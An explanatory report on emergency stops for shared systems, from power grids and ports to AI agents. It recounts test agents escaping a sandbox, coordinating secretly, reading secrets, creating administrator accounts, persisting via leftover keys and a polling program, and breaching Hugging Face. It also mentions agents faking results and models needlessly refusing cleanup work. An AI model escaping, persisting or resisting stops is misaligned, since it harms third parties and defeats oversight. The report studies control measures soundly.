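FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from a German forum on grid technology, counted about 315,000 installations that needed new settings. These were systems of more than 10 kilowatts that had started up since September 2005, so owners of small home rooftop systems did not have to do anything. According to ECOLEX's summary, *System Stability Network Ordinance* (2012), a government ordinance of July 2012 made local grid companies responsible for the retrofit. Changing a setting in an inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid, is fairly simple, but doing it at hundreds of thousands of sites took years. Pv magazine's *Germany retrofits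 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) attributed delays to the number of grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers involved.

Newer inverters lower their output gradually as the grid frequency rises. German systems have done this since 2012, according to Bernd Engel of the Technical University of Braunschweig, quoted in pv Europe's *Fact check*. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that the behaviour has been mandatory across Europe since 2018.

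### Spreading the thresholds of 1,000 devices

Suppose 1,000 identical solar plants each supply 1 megawatt (MW), and a fault elsewhere leaves the grid with 250 MW more power than it needs. The frequency climbs to 50.2 Hz and keeps rising until the surplus is gone. The table compares five ways of setting how the plants respond, assuming nothing else on the grid does.

| How the plants respond | Plants that disconnect | Result |
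|---|---|---|
| All at 50.2 Hz | 1,000 | 750 MW short |
| In ten groups of 100, at 50.2 Hz, 50.3 Hz and so on | 300 | 50 MW short |
| One at a time, with thresholds 0.001 Hz apart | 250 | Balanced at about 50.45 Hz |
| Each after a random delay of up to a minute, if the frequency is still above 50.2 Hz | 500 | 250 MW short |
| Each lowers its output by 1% for every 0.01 Hz above 50.2 Hz | None | Balanced at 50.45 Hz |

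If each plant has its own threshold, the largest single loss is 1 MW, and plants stop disconnecting once the surplus is gone. Setting thresholds by group is less precise but easier to arrange. One option in FNN's study was to give different types of inverter different thresholds. The amount of power lost at each threshold then depends on how many plants use that type. If 600 of the 1,000 plants used the same inverter, they would still disconnect together.

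Random delays work less well here because the plants respond to the frequency, not to the surplus. After 15 seconds, 250 plants have disconnected and supply matches demand, but the frequency is still high, so plants keep disconnecting for another 15 seconds until it falls back to 50.2 Hz. The grid then has a shortage as large as the original surplus, which is still much better than a shortage of 750 MW.

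### Data centres leaving the grid in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the consequences in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

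Protective equipment cut off the faulty line within a fraction of a second, as it should. Many line faults clear by themselves, so automatic controls then tried to switch the line back on three times at each end. The fault was still there, and the nearby area had six voltage dips within 82 seconds. Each lasted less than 0.07 seconds and lowered the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Data centres have batteries for voltage dips and usually return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and typically, after three within a minute, they switch to their backup supply and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that point and did not return for hours.

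In total, data centres took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* counts 60 data centres. That headline overstates the danger, because NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage rose enough to threaten reliability. Operators did have to switch off voltage-support equipment to bring the voltage back to normal. NERC was more concerned about the future, since planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of power stations but not for the loss of so much demand.

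Counting dips makes sense for a single data centre, because several in quick succession could be the start of a longer power cut. A needless switch to backup also costs the owner very little. If it costs $10,000 in fuel and staff time, and an outage would cost $10 million, then under the cost rule for triggers the owner should switch when the chance of an outage exceeds about 0.1%, but this calculation leaves out the effect on the grid.

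The same thing happened in February 2025, with another loss of about 1,500 MW, and on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. That morning, part of a 230-kilovolt line pulled free of its fitting. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility. About 2,970 MW of demand left the grid 24 seconds after the first fault. With less power flowing through the lines, the voltage rose, and 67 seconds later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Data centres that had stayed connected through the fault may therefore have disconnected because others had.

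PJM puts the total at 3,800 to 3,900 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two steps, and calls it the largest such loss in its history. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. It reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

### Rules for staying connected

Once such an event begins, the losses happen in seconds and leave operators little or no room to respond in real time, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The remedy therefore has to be built into the machines' settings beforehand.

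NERC first issued recommendations in a September 2025 alert. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures, according to NERC's stronger second alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), issued on 4 May 2026. It listed seven "essential actions", but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Companies had until 3 August to answer questions about their progress, and the July loss happened 12 days before that deadline.

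Binding standards are being developed. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. According to Wharton, NERC's first standards were to cover connection requirements and the data that planners need. Rules on which disturbances a data centre must tolerate were to follow in 2027. PJM's proposal is meant to keep data centres connected during disturbances on the power lines (PJM, 2026).

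Texas already has such a rule. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026), from the state's grid operator, defines "ride through" as the ability to stay connected during brief, normal disturbances. The rule, which took effect on 1 August 2026, is in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). A large data centre must stay connected for at least these times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
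|---|---|
| 110 to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | No limit |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Under the rule, a data centre may draw less power during a deep voltage dip but must generally return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. All six dips in Virginia in 2024 were short enough for the rule to require data centres to stay connected. The rule also bans them from disconnecting merely because of the number of dips. If the equipment can't work without a dip counter, it must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would have just covered the six in Virginia, which occurred within 82 seconds.

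A shared minimum time could cause data centres to disconnect together if each one disconnected as soon as that time had passed. The Texas rule addresses this by requiring protective equipment to keep them connected for as long as the hardware allows, so data centres with different hardware should disconnect at different times.

However, the rule exempts most data centres that were running or had firm agreements to connect by 14 November 2025, unless they later make a large enough change. Until 2028, it also lets any data centre disconnect to protect sensitive equipment if the voltage stays more than 8% above normal for five seconds. High voltage caused the second loss in Virginia in July 2026, so a similar chain reaction could still happen in Texas. Industrial customers also dispute the operator's authority to impose the rule, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers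 online* reported that they might sue.

If a data centre fails to ride through a disturbance and its continued operation poses an imminent risk, ERCOT may order it off the grid until it shows that it complies. A separate Texas law, Senate Bill 6 of June 2025, covers power shortages. Utility Dive reports that large, non-critical users must accept cuts when the operator has to disconnect customers to protect the grid. Those of 75 MW or more can also volunteer to cut demand on request. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that the law also gives the operator a power nicknamed the "kill switch", which lets it disconnect data centres and other large users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress.

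In July 2026, the state's utility commission decided that an emergency cut to a data centre with its own power station next door may exceed that station's capacity, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Such cuts also take a lot of demand off the grid, but they come when supply is short, and the grid operator can choose their size and make them in stages.

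### Generators that disconnected in Spain

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation reports that restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The official investigation's final report, published in March 2026, found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists several interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators in Spain that quickly cut their output or disconnected. Together these caused voltage to rise rapidly and led to a cascade of further disconnections. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) adds that this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

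A generator that disconnects at high voltage protects its own equipment, but it can also raise the voltage for other generators, because the lines then carry less power and the generator can no longer help hold the voltage down. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* says manufacturers' data showed that many inverters in small solar installations also disconnected because of high voltage. The investigators noted that small systems are sensitive to this even when the voltage on the main transmission lines is within limits.

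Self-protection was clearly part of the cascade, but it may not account for every generator's disconnection. The investigators' earlier factual report, of October 2025, described a loss of about 930 MW of wind and solar power within roughly a second, after other generators had already disconnected. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that overvoltage protection explained some of these disconnections but that the cause of most was unknown at the time.

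As the frequency fell, another automatic safeguard began disconnecting customers in both countries to reduce demand. This is the usual defence against a shortage of power, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It may have made the problem worse, since losing demand tends to raise the voltage, as it did in Virginia.

### DP World's disconnected ports

DP World Australia handles about 40% of the country's freight trade. On Friday 10 November 2023, its staff found an intruder in its corporate network and disconnected the network from the internet. DP World's *Cybersecurity incident* explains that this also cut the connections its ports needed for operations on land.

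DP World's terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle were all affected at once. Cranes could still unload ships, but trucks could not enter or leave, according to The Conversation's *Major cyberattack on Australian ports suggests sabotage by a foreign state actor*. Operations resumed after three days, according to DW's *DP World ports in Australia reopen after cyber attack* (2023). By then some 30,000 containers were waiting. Jose reports in *DP World Says Hackers Stole Australian Ports Employee Data* that the company cleared the backlog by 20 November, a week after operations resumed.

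The disconnection did not prevent the intruder from stealing employees' personal data. DP World found no ransomware, malware that locks a company's computers until it pays. The public evidence does not show whether DP World cut the connection before the intruder could install any or the intruder never meant to.

The decision can still be judged by what DP World knew at the time. Suppose ransomware would have closed the terminals for 30 days. Disconnecting closes them for three days either way, so it saves 27 days if the attack would have happened. By the cost rule, disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 3/(3 + 27), or 10%. If ransomware would have closed the terminals for only ten days, the chance must be above 30%. The company did not yet know how far the intruder had got, so a 10% chance seems plausible and the disconnection was probably reasonable. But the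 calculation counts only lost days at the terminals, and much of the cost of those days fell on importers and trucking companies, who had no say in the decision.

A smaller stop might have protected the network with less disruption. SBS's *DP World* reports that the company arranged for people to collect vital medical supplies during the shutdown, which means the gates could handle at least a few trucks. If the gate systems had had their own restricted connection to trucking companies, DP World could have isolated its corporate network first and closed the gates only if it saw signs that the intruder had reached the gate systems. Engineers have to build and test that separation beforehand, because staff can't easily tell which systems are safe during an intrusion.

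### Choosing a remedy

Staggered thresholds work only if each stop eases the problem for the remaining machines. This holds at 50.2 Hz, because each solar plant that disconnects slows the rise in frequency. At 49.5 Hz, however, each plant that disconnects lowers the frequency further and pushes the next plant past its threshold, so staggering turns one large loss into a quick series of small ones. High voltage in Spain had much the same effect. In these cases the machines need to stay connected while something else, such as reserve power or equipment that lowers the voltage, corrects the problem.

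**Riding through** suits disturbances that end quickly. It would have prevented most of the loss in Virginia in 2024, where each voltage dip lasted less than a tenth of a second. In Spain, operators would also have had to lower the voltage, because no equipment can tolerate rising voltage indefinitely.

A random delay can achieve the same thing if each machine checks again before stopping and keeps running if the trouble has passed. It is also easy to implement, because the machines don't need to communicate or have individually assigned thresholds. But a machine in immediate danger can't wait, and if the trouble lasts, the machines may overshoot as the solar plants did in the example.

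Independent suppliers help when the common cause is a fault in one product. Suppose 1,000 machines run one company's software, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops them all. If five companies each supply 200 machines, with the same chance of a fault and no faults in common, the chance that at least one group stops rises to 4.9%, but the chance that all 1,000 stop in the same year falls to one in ten billion. The average number of machines stopped per year is the same, but the smaller, more frequent stops do less harm if the shared resource can tolerate losing 200 machines but not 1,000.

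Competitors can also take over some of the work. While DP World's terminals were shut, Jim Wilson of Shipping Australia, which represents shipping lines, expected competitors such as Patrick to handle some of DP World's containers, according to Senator James Paterson's *DP World hack strands 30,000 shipping containers*. Competitors can do this only if they have spare capacity and don't depend on the same network.

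Using several suppliers would not have solved the 50.2 Hz problem, because all of them had to build in the same threshold. Regulators therefore need to check what happens when every machine obeys a rule at once. Sometimes they want machines to stop together. Stock exchanges, for example, all halt trading at the same time so that sellers can't move to an exchange that is still open. On a power grid, however, devices that all shut down at once can cause the blackout that their protection is meant to help them survive.

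## Stopping software agents that act on shared networks

Unlike a solar inverter, which stops affecting the grid as soon as it disconnects, an AI software agent may leave behind accounts it created, jobs it scheduled and messages that other agents will act on. Whoever stops the agent has to deal with those as well.

### How an agent's text becomes an action

The AI model inside an agent only produces text. Suppose a haulage company uses an agent to book truck slots on a port's website. The company's program sends the model instructions and a list of tools, which are operations it may request. The model returns a structured request, such as a booking for gate 2 at 14:00. The program, which is conventional software, adds the company's access token and sends the request to the port's server. It passes the server's reply back to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished.

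If a fault makes the agent book every slot at the port, someone can interrupt it at seven points. The table gives approximate times for each, measured from when someone gives the order.

| Where to cut | Who controls it | How fast it works | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The AI company or whoever else hosts the model | Seconds | Commands already sent, scheduled jobs, and the agent itself if its program can switch to another model |
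| Program that runs the agent | The operator | Seconds | Jobs it started on other machines, and other copies of the program |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them, and often the operator | Immediately, or when the token expires | Sessions already open, and access through other credentials |
| Tools | The operator or the tool's supplier | Seconds | Anything the agent can do with its other tools |
| Network connection | The operator or its hosting company | Seconds to minutes | The program itself, which may send queued messages when it reconnects |
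| Cloud account | The operator or the cloud provider | Minutes | Copies in other accounts |
| Site it acts on | The site's owner | Seconds, if the site can recognise the agent | The agent's activity on every other site |

A port can block a haulage company's account without knowing which model the company's agent uses. If the company's human dispatchers share that account, they lose access too. The company could stop only the agent, but at 3 a.m. it may have nobody awake to do it.

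Credentials can keep working after their owner revokes them. Many access tokens are signed passes that a site accepts without checking a central record, so a stolen token works until it expires. If tokens expire after ten minutes, a stolen one can be used for at most that long. Anyone who has the signing key can also issue new tokens until the owner replaces the key.

Stopping an agent suddenly can leave a task half finished. An agent moving a truck's booking from 14:00 to 16:00 might be stopped after it has cancelled the first slot but before it has reserved the second, leaving the truck with neither. Trading firms face a similar problem when a kill switch cancels their orders, because they still have to deal with their remaining positions. For a minor fault, the agent should complete or undo the current transaction before it stops. If it is breaking into another company's computers, it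 should stop at once.

A capable agent may also act to get around a stop, so the control must lie outside its reach.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got out of the test environment, communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face.

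*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents were on their improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts but relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it acknowledges that these AI readers were often unreliable.

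The timeline below comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the incident on 5 July are unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
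| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal software package service | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and starts rebuilding it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | |
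| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity in its own systems | Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | It blocks ExploitGym entirely and cuts network access |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shuts down the models involved and locks away their weights |

The best opportunity to stop the agents came on 27 June, when staff had already found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Pausing an internal test inconveniences few people. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would cost $100,000 in delayed research and an intrusion would cost $10 million. Under the cost rule for triggers, staff should then pause the test whenever the chance of an intrusion is above about 1%. The evidence that day surely justified a higher estimate.

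The shutdown on 5 July was more forceful but brief. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

It is not clear what ended the attack. METR found that many agents in two separate batches stopped at the same point early on 12 July, but could not determine why. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the cutoff was probably not a response to the attack.

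According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents involved sometimes asked each other to stop. One agent posted a request to hold while it prepared to copy data, and others waited. Another group ignored requests to pause. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part. Unlike a request to pause, cutting agents' network access does not depend on their cooperation.

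### How the two companies found the source

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI-based system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, but it could not stop the agents from attacking somebody else.

Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters needlessly blocked this cleanup work because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

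On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff investigating their own alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the intrusion when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked.

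While investigating, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI therefore identified the source nine days after the break-in began. If the companies had compared server names and accounts on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner.

### Ten days to stop everything

On 19 July, the first order to stop came five hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. Staff deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the tests.

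Besides stopping the tests, staff spent the first hours of 20 July shutting down six groups of software containers that the models had created, disabling 311 repositories that carried the agents' messages, and removing 22 administrator accounts. They then cut the test environment's outbound network access and later removed the package service from the environment.

Some of what the agents left behind was reusable. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. At Hugging Face, agents had installed a small program that checked for new commands every five seconds. Shutting down the model would have stopped the commands, but the program would have kept checking for them until somebody removed it.

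OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible. They then found another version of the model that few people were using, and shut it down on 29 July. An operator that doesn't keep a complete list of its running models can't be sure it has stopped them all.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI now uses other AI models to monitor its agents' actions and written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

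On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a good reason to let a test continue, so staff who are unsure would stop it. Detector accuracy therefore matters less than it would if staff had to prove harm first, although frequent false alarms would interrupt a great deal of research. OpenAI's August report gives no false-alarm rate.

The rule would have helped on 19 July if the 12:03 alert had paged staff immediately. Unless they could rule out a problem, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

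The 30-minute limit covers only the investigation. In an August statement, OpenAI set a separate goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. Together, the two periods could let an agent run for an hour. During the July incident, agents posted an average of roughly 550 messages and files an hour on their main message board.

The same statement requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations when they involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the monitoring also covers every use of the company's more capable Astra model. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their answers.

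OpenAI tested the system by replaying records of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted security staff in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not a fair test of how the system would handle a new kind of incident, because OpenAI had studied these agents' behaviour in detail and improved its monitoring methods with hindsight.

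On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The stop seems to have gone less well, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed.

Later that week, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to have to pause again.

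### Towards automatic shutdown

In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if staff did not respond to a page. It eventually wanted severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. It has since introduced Control Room, which comes much closer to that aim.

OpenAI's Control Room gives every research job an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it must get permission from Control Room. To stop a job, staff withdraw its permission. A monitoring model can also stop a job without staff. A stop takes at most 35 seconds, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI hopes to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time.

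If Control Room fails, the models stop until it is working again. This resembles the reactor's spring-closed feed valve. It also creates a risk of a correlated stop, since one fault could halt all the research that depends on Control Room. That risk seems acceptable for research, but a hospital or port that relied on the same models would need a backup before accepting it.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. At that time the fail-safe setting covered research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system, which addresses the problem of the forgotten copy in July.

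Even 35 seconds can be too long. In that time, the faulty agent in the earlier example would send 35,000 excess requests to a database that could absorb 10,000. The database therefore needs its own limit on requests, which can take effect before anyone contacts the AI company. Control Room also does not address work the agent has already handed to other software, such as a job scheduled for midnight.

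### Ordinary overload

Most software that strains a shared service does so through heavy use rather than an attempted break-in. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies, can overload a site by sending too many requests. People can also overload a volunteer project by using AI to write reports faster than the volunteers can read them.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth it used to serve images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps ready on servers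 near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres.

A site can throttle traffic by limiting each internet address to, say, 60 requests a minute and telling any program that exceeds the limit to try again later. But a crawler that spreads its requests across 10,000 addresses can send 30 a minute from each, or 300,000 in total, without exceeding the limit. A site can also ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary.

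Some volunteer projects use Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before loading a page. A person's browser solves it once and receives a temporary pass. A crawler that discards its pass after every request must solve the puzzle each time. At one second per page, 10 million pages would take 116 days of computing. The puzzle works like Naor's toll on a queue, except that it requires computing time instead of money.

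GNOME, which develops free desktop software, reported in March 2025 that its code-hosting site had received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and only about 3% had passed the site's computational puzzle. Most of the rest probably came from bots, although some people's browsers can't run the puzzle. A crawler's owner can also decide that the pages are worth the computing time needed to solve it.

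Puzzles that browsers must solve don't spare maintainers from reading plausible but false bug reports. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people who found security flaws. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, explained why in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). More than 15% of reports had previously been genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Volunteers therefore had to read at least 20 reports to find a real flaw, compared with about seven before. Ending the payments removed an incentive to send bad reports, but it may also discourage some people who would have found real flaws.

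Hosting companies have introduced broader limits. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. On GitHub, the largest code host, outsiders usually propose changes to a project through pull requests. In February 2026 GitHub began letting projects switch these off or accept them only from approved contributors. GitHub's settings protect maintainers' time but make it harder for newcomers to contribute useful corrections.

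### Identifying agents and their operators

A site could apply much narrower limits if it knew which agent was making each request and who was responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes identifiers for this purpose, as well as separate channels for agents' traffic, shared systems for reporting incidents, and ways to undo agents' actions. If the haulage company's faulty agent had an identifier, the port could restrict it while the company's human dispatchers continued to book slots.

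Basic identifiers for agents already exist. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an operator signs its agent's requests with a secret key, and a website checks the signature with a matching public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature is harder to fake than a name typed into a request, but it identifies the operator's service, not necessarily the customer who gave the agent its task. A port dealing with a thousand agents from one AI company would still need that company's help to find the faulty one.

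Signing is also voluntary. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used other people's leaked credentials, so relying on agents to identify themselves would probably have done little to help Hugging Face. A site could refuse all unsigned requests, but it would also turn away most human visitors. Identifiers are therefore most useful against faults in agents whose operators want to cooperate.

### Shared incident channels

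A shared channel would have been more useful in July. Hugging Face could have posted the suspicious server names and accounts it had found, and every AI company could have searched its own records for them. Like a network breaker, the channel would need a way to check that reports were authentic. It would also need people on duty at weekends, since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday.

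AI companies and their victims still report incidents mainly through direct contact and public statements. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Such investigations can improve future emergency stops but are too slow to trigger one. METR's staff arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, sixteen days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

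### Circuit breakers for markets of agents

The circuit breaker that Tomašev and colleagues sketched would respond to unusual activity among many agents that trade services. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), another paper led by Tomašev, proposes keeping such markets partly separate from the human economy, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread. The operators of an agent market might, for example, limit how much real money enters or leaves it each hour. Both papers are theoretical, and neither reports a trial of a breaker.

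US trading halts work because all the exchanges follow one index and one rule. A circuit breaker for software agents would probably need something similar. When agents buy computing time on one site, data on another and translation on a third, no common index tracks their trades and no authority oversees them all. Each site's operator would see only part of a surge. If one site paused, the agents could move to the others and overload them.

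Deciding what to pause would also be difficult. Tomašev and colleagues would let essential activity continue, but every operator has reason to call its own agents essential. A hospital's agent ordering blood should clearly keep running, while one ordering office furniture can wait. Somebody has to classify agents before an emergency and check their operators' claims.

A marketplace run by a single company would be a sensible place for a first trial, because the company can see every trade and pause all trading. The company could replay past trading with different thresholds to estimate how many needless stops each would cause, then try the breaker with agents that handle only small sums. The replay would not show how traders behave once they know the threshold, just as stock prices from before a breaker existed do not.

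## Who may order a stop and how the order is verified

A company that runs its own marketplace for AI agents can pause it without asking anyone. On a road or a railway, the person who notices a danger often has no authority to halt the traffic, and those who do may be miles away. Letting more people order a stop lets stops happen sooner but also makes mistakes and misuse more likely.

### From bystanders to governments

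Early railways let almost everyone who worked near the track stop a train. Perez cites the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others to carry detonators, small explosive charges that they could clip to the rail. A passing wheel set off the charge, and any driver who heard it had to stop.

Passengers have less power to stop a train. If someone pulls the alarm on a modern train standing at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the alarm only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. If passengers can only request a stop, they need to know that somebody has received the request.

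Alarms that anyone can use also attract pranks. Greater Anglia, an English train company, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

Trained staff know more about the machine but can misread a familiar alarm. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff blamed high pressure on a common drainage problem when the cause was a toxic chemical. The chemical's release killed four workers. The best-trained person may also be somewhere they can't see the hazard. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one.

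A company can stop its whole fleet at once, but it usually loses money by doing so. A public authority doesn't have that conflict of interest and can bind competing companies, but it often has to follow a slower procedure. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to order it. Aviation regulators can act without a court. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, Europe's regulator on 12 March and the US regulator on 13 March, all before investigators had established the cause.

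| Who orders the stop | Typical speed | Knowledge | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | Seconds, if somebody acts | Can see the hazard but may not know what a stop will do | Pranks and panic |
| Trained staff | Seconds to minutes | Know the machine and how to shut it down | Misreading a familiar alarm |
| The operator | Minutes to days | Knows the whole fleet but may not see harm to others | Delay, because stopping costs it money |
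| A public authority | Minutes if a law has set up a channel, otherwise days or longer | Can gather evidence from everyone affected but may lack technical detail | Orders that are too broad or politically motivated |

Emergency officials in California can already send geofencing messages to robotaxi companies, but no public authority has a similar channel for most AI systems.

### Who stops harmful AI systems

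Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anybody stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements under rules he had set in advance and decided the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

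Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases (80%). In the other 241, companies or other private institutions halted 76 systems, government agencies 58, and courts 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34, and an automatic cutoff inside the system stopped only 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but either the legal authority or the technology was missing.

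| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Incidents involving agents resembled the physical cases. In 30 of 35 incidents, mostly involving vehicles and robots, the technology to stop the system was missing, so a law that merely authorised someone to stop it would not have helped much. The "physical" category is broad, though, and includes 18 chatbots, most of them linked to self-harm or bad medical advice.

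The 80% figure probably makes stops of dangerous AI systems look rarer than they are. The database contains only reported incidents, and people rarely report a stop that prevents harm. Perez also counted an incident as having no stop if the system was withdrawn only after the harm was done. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop.

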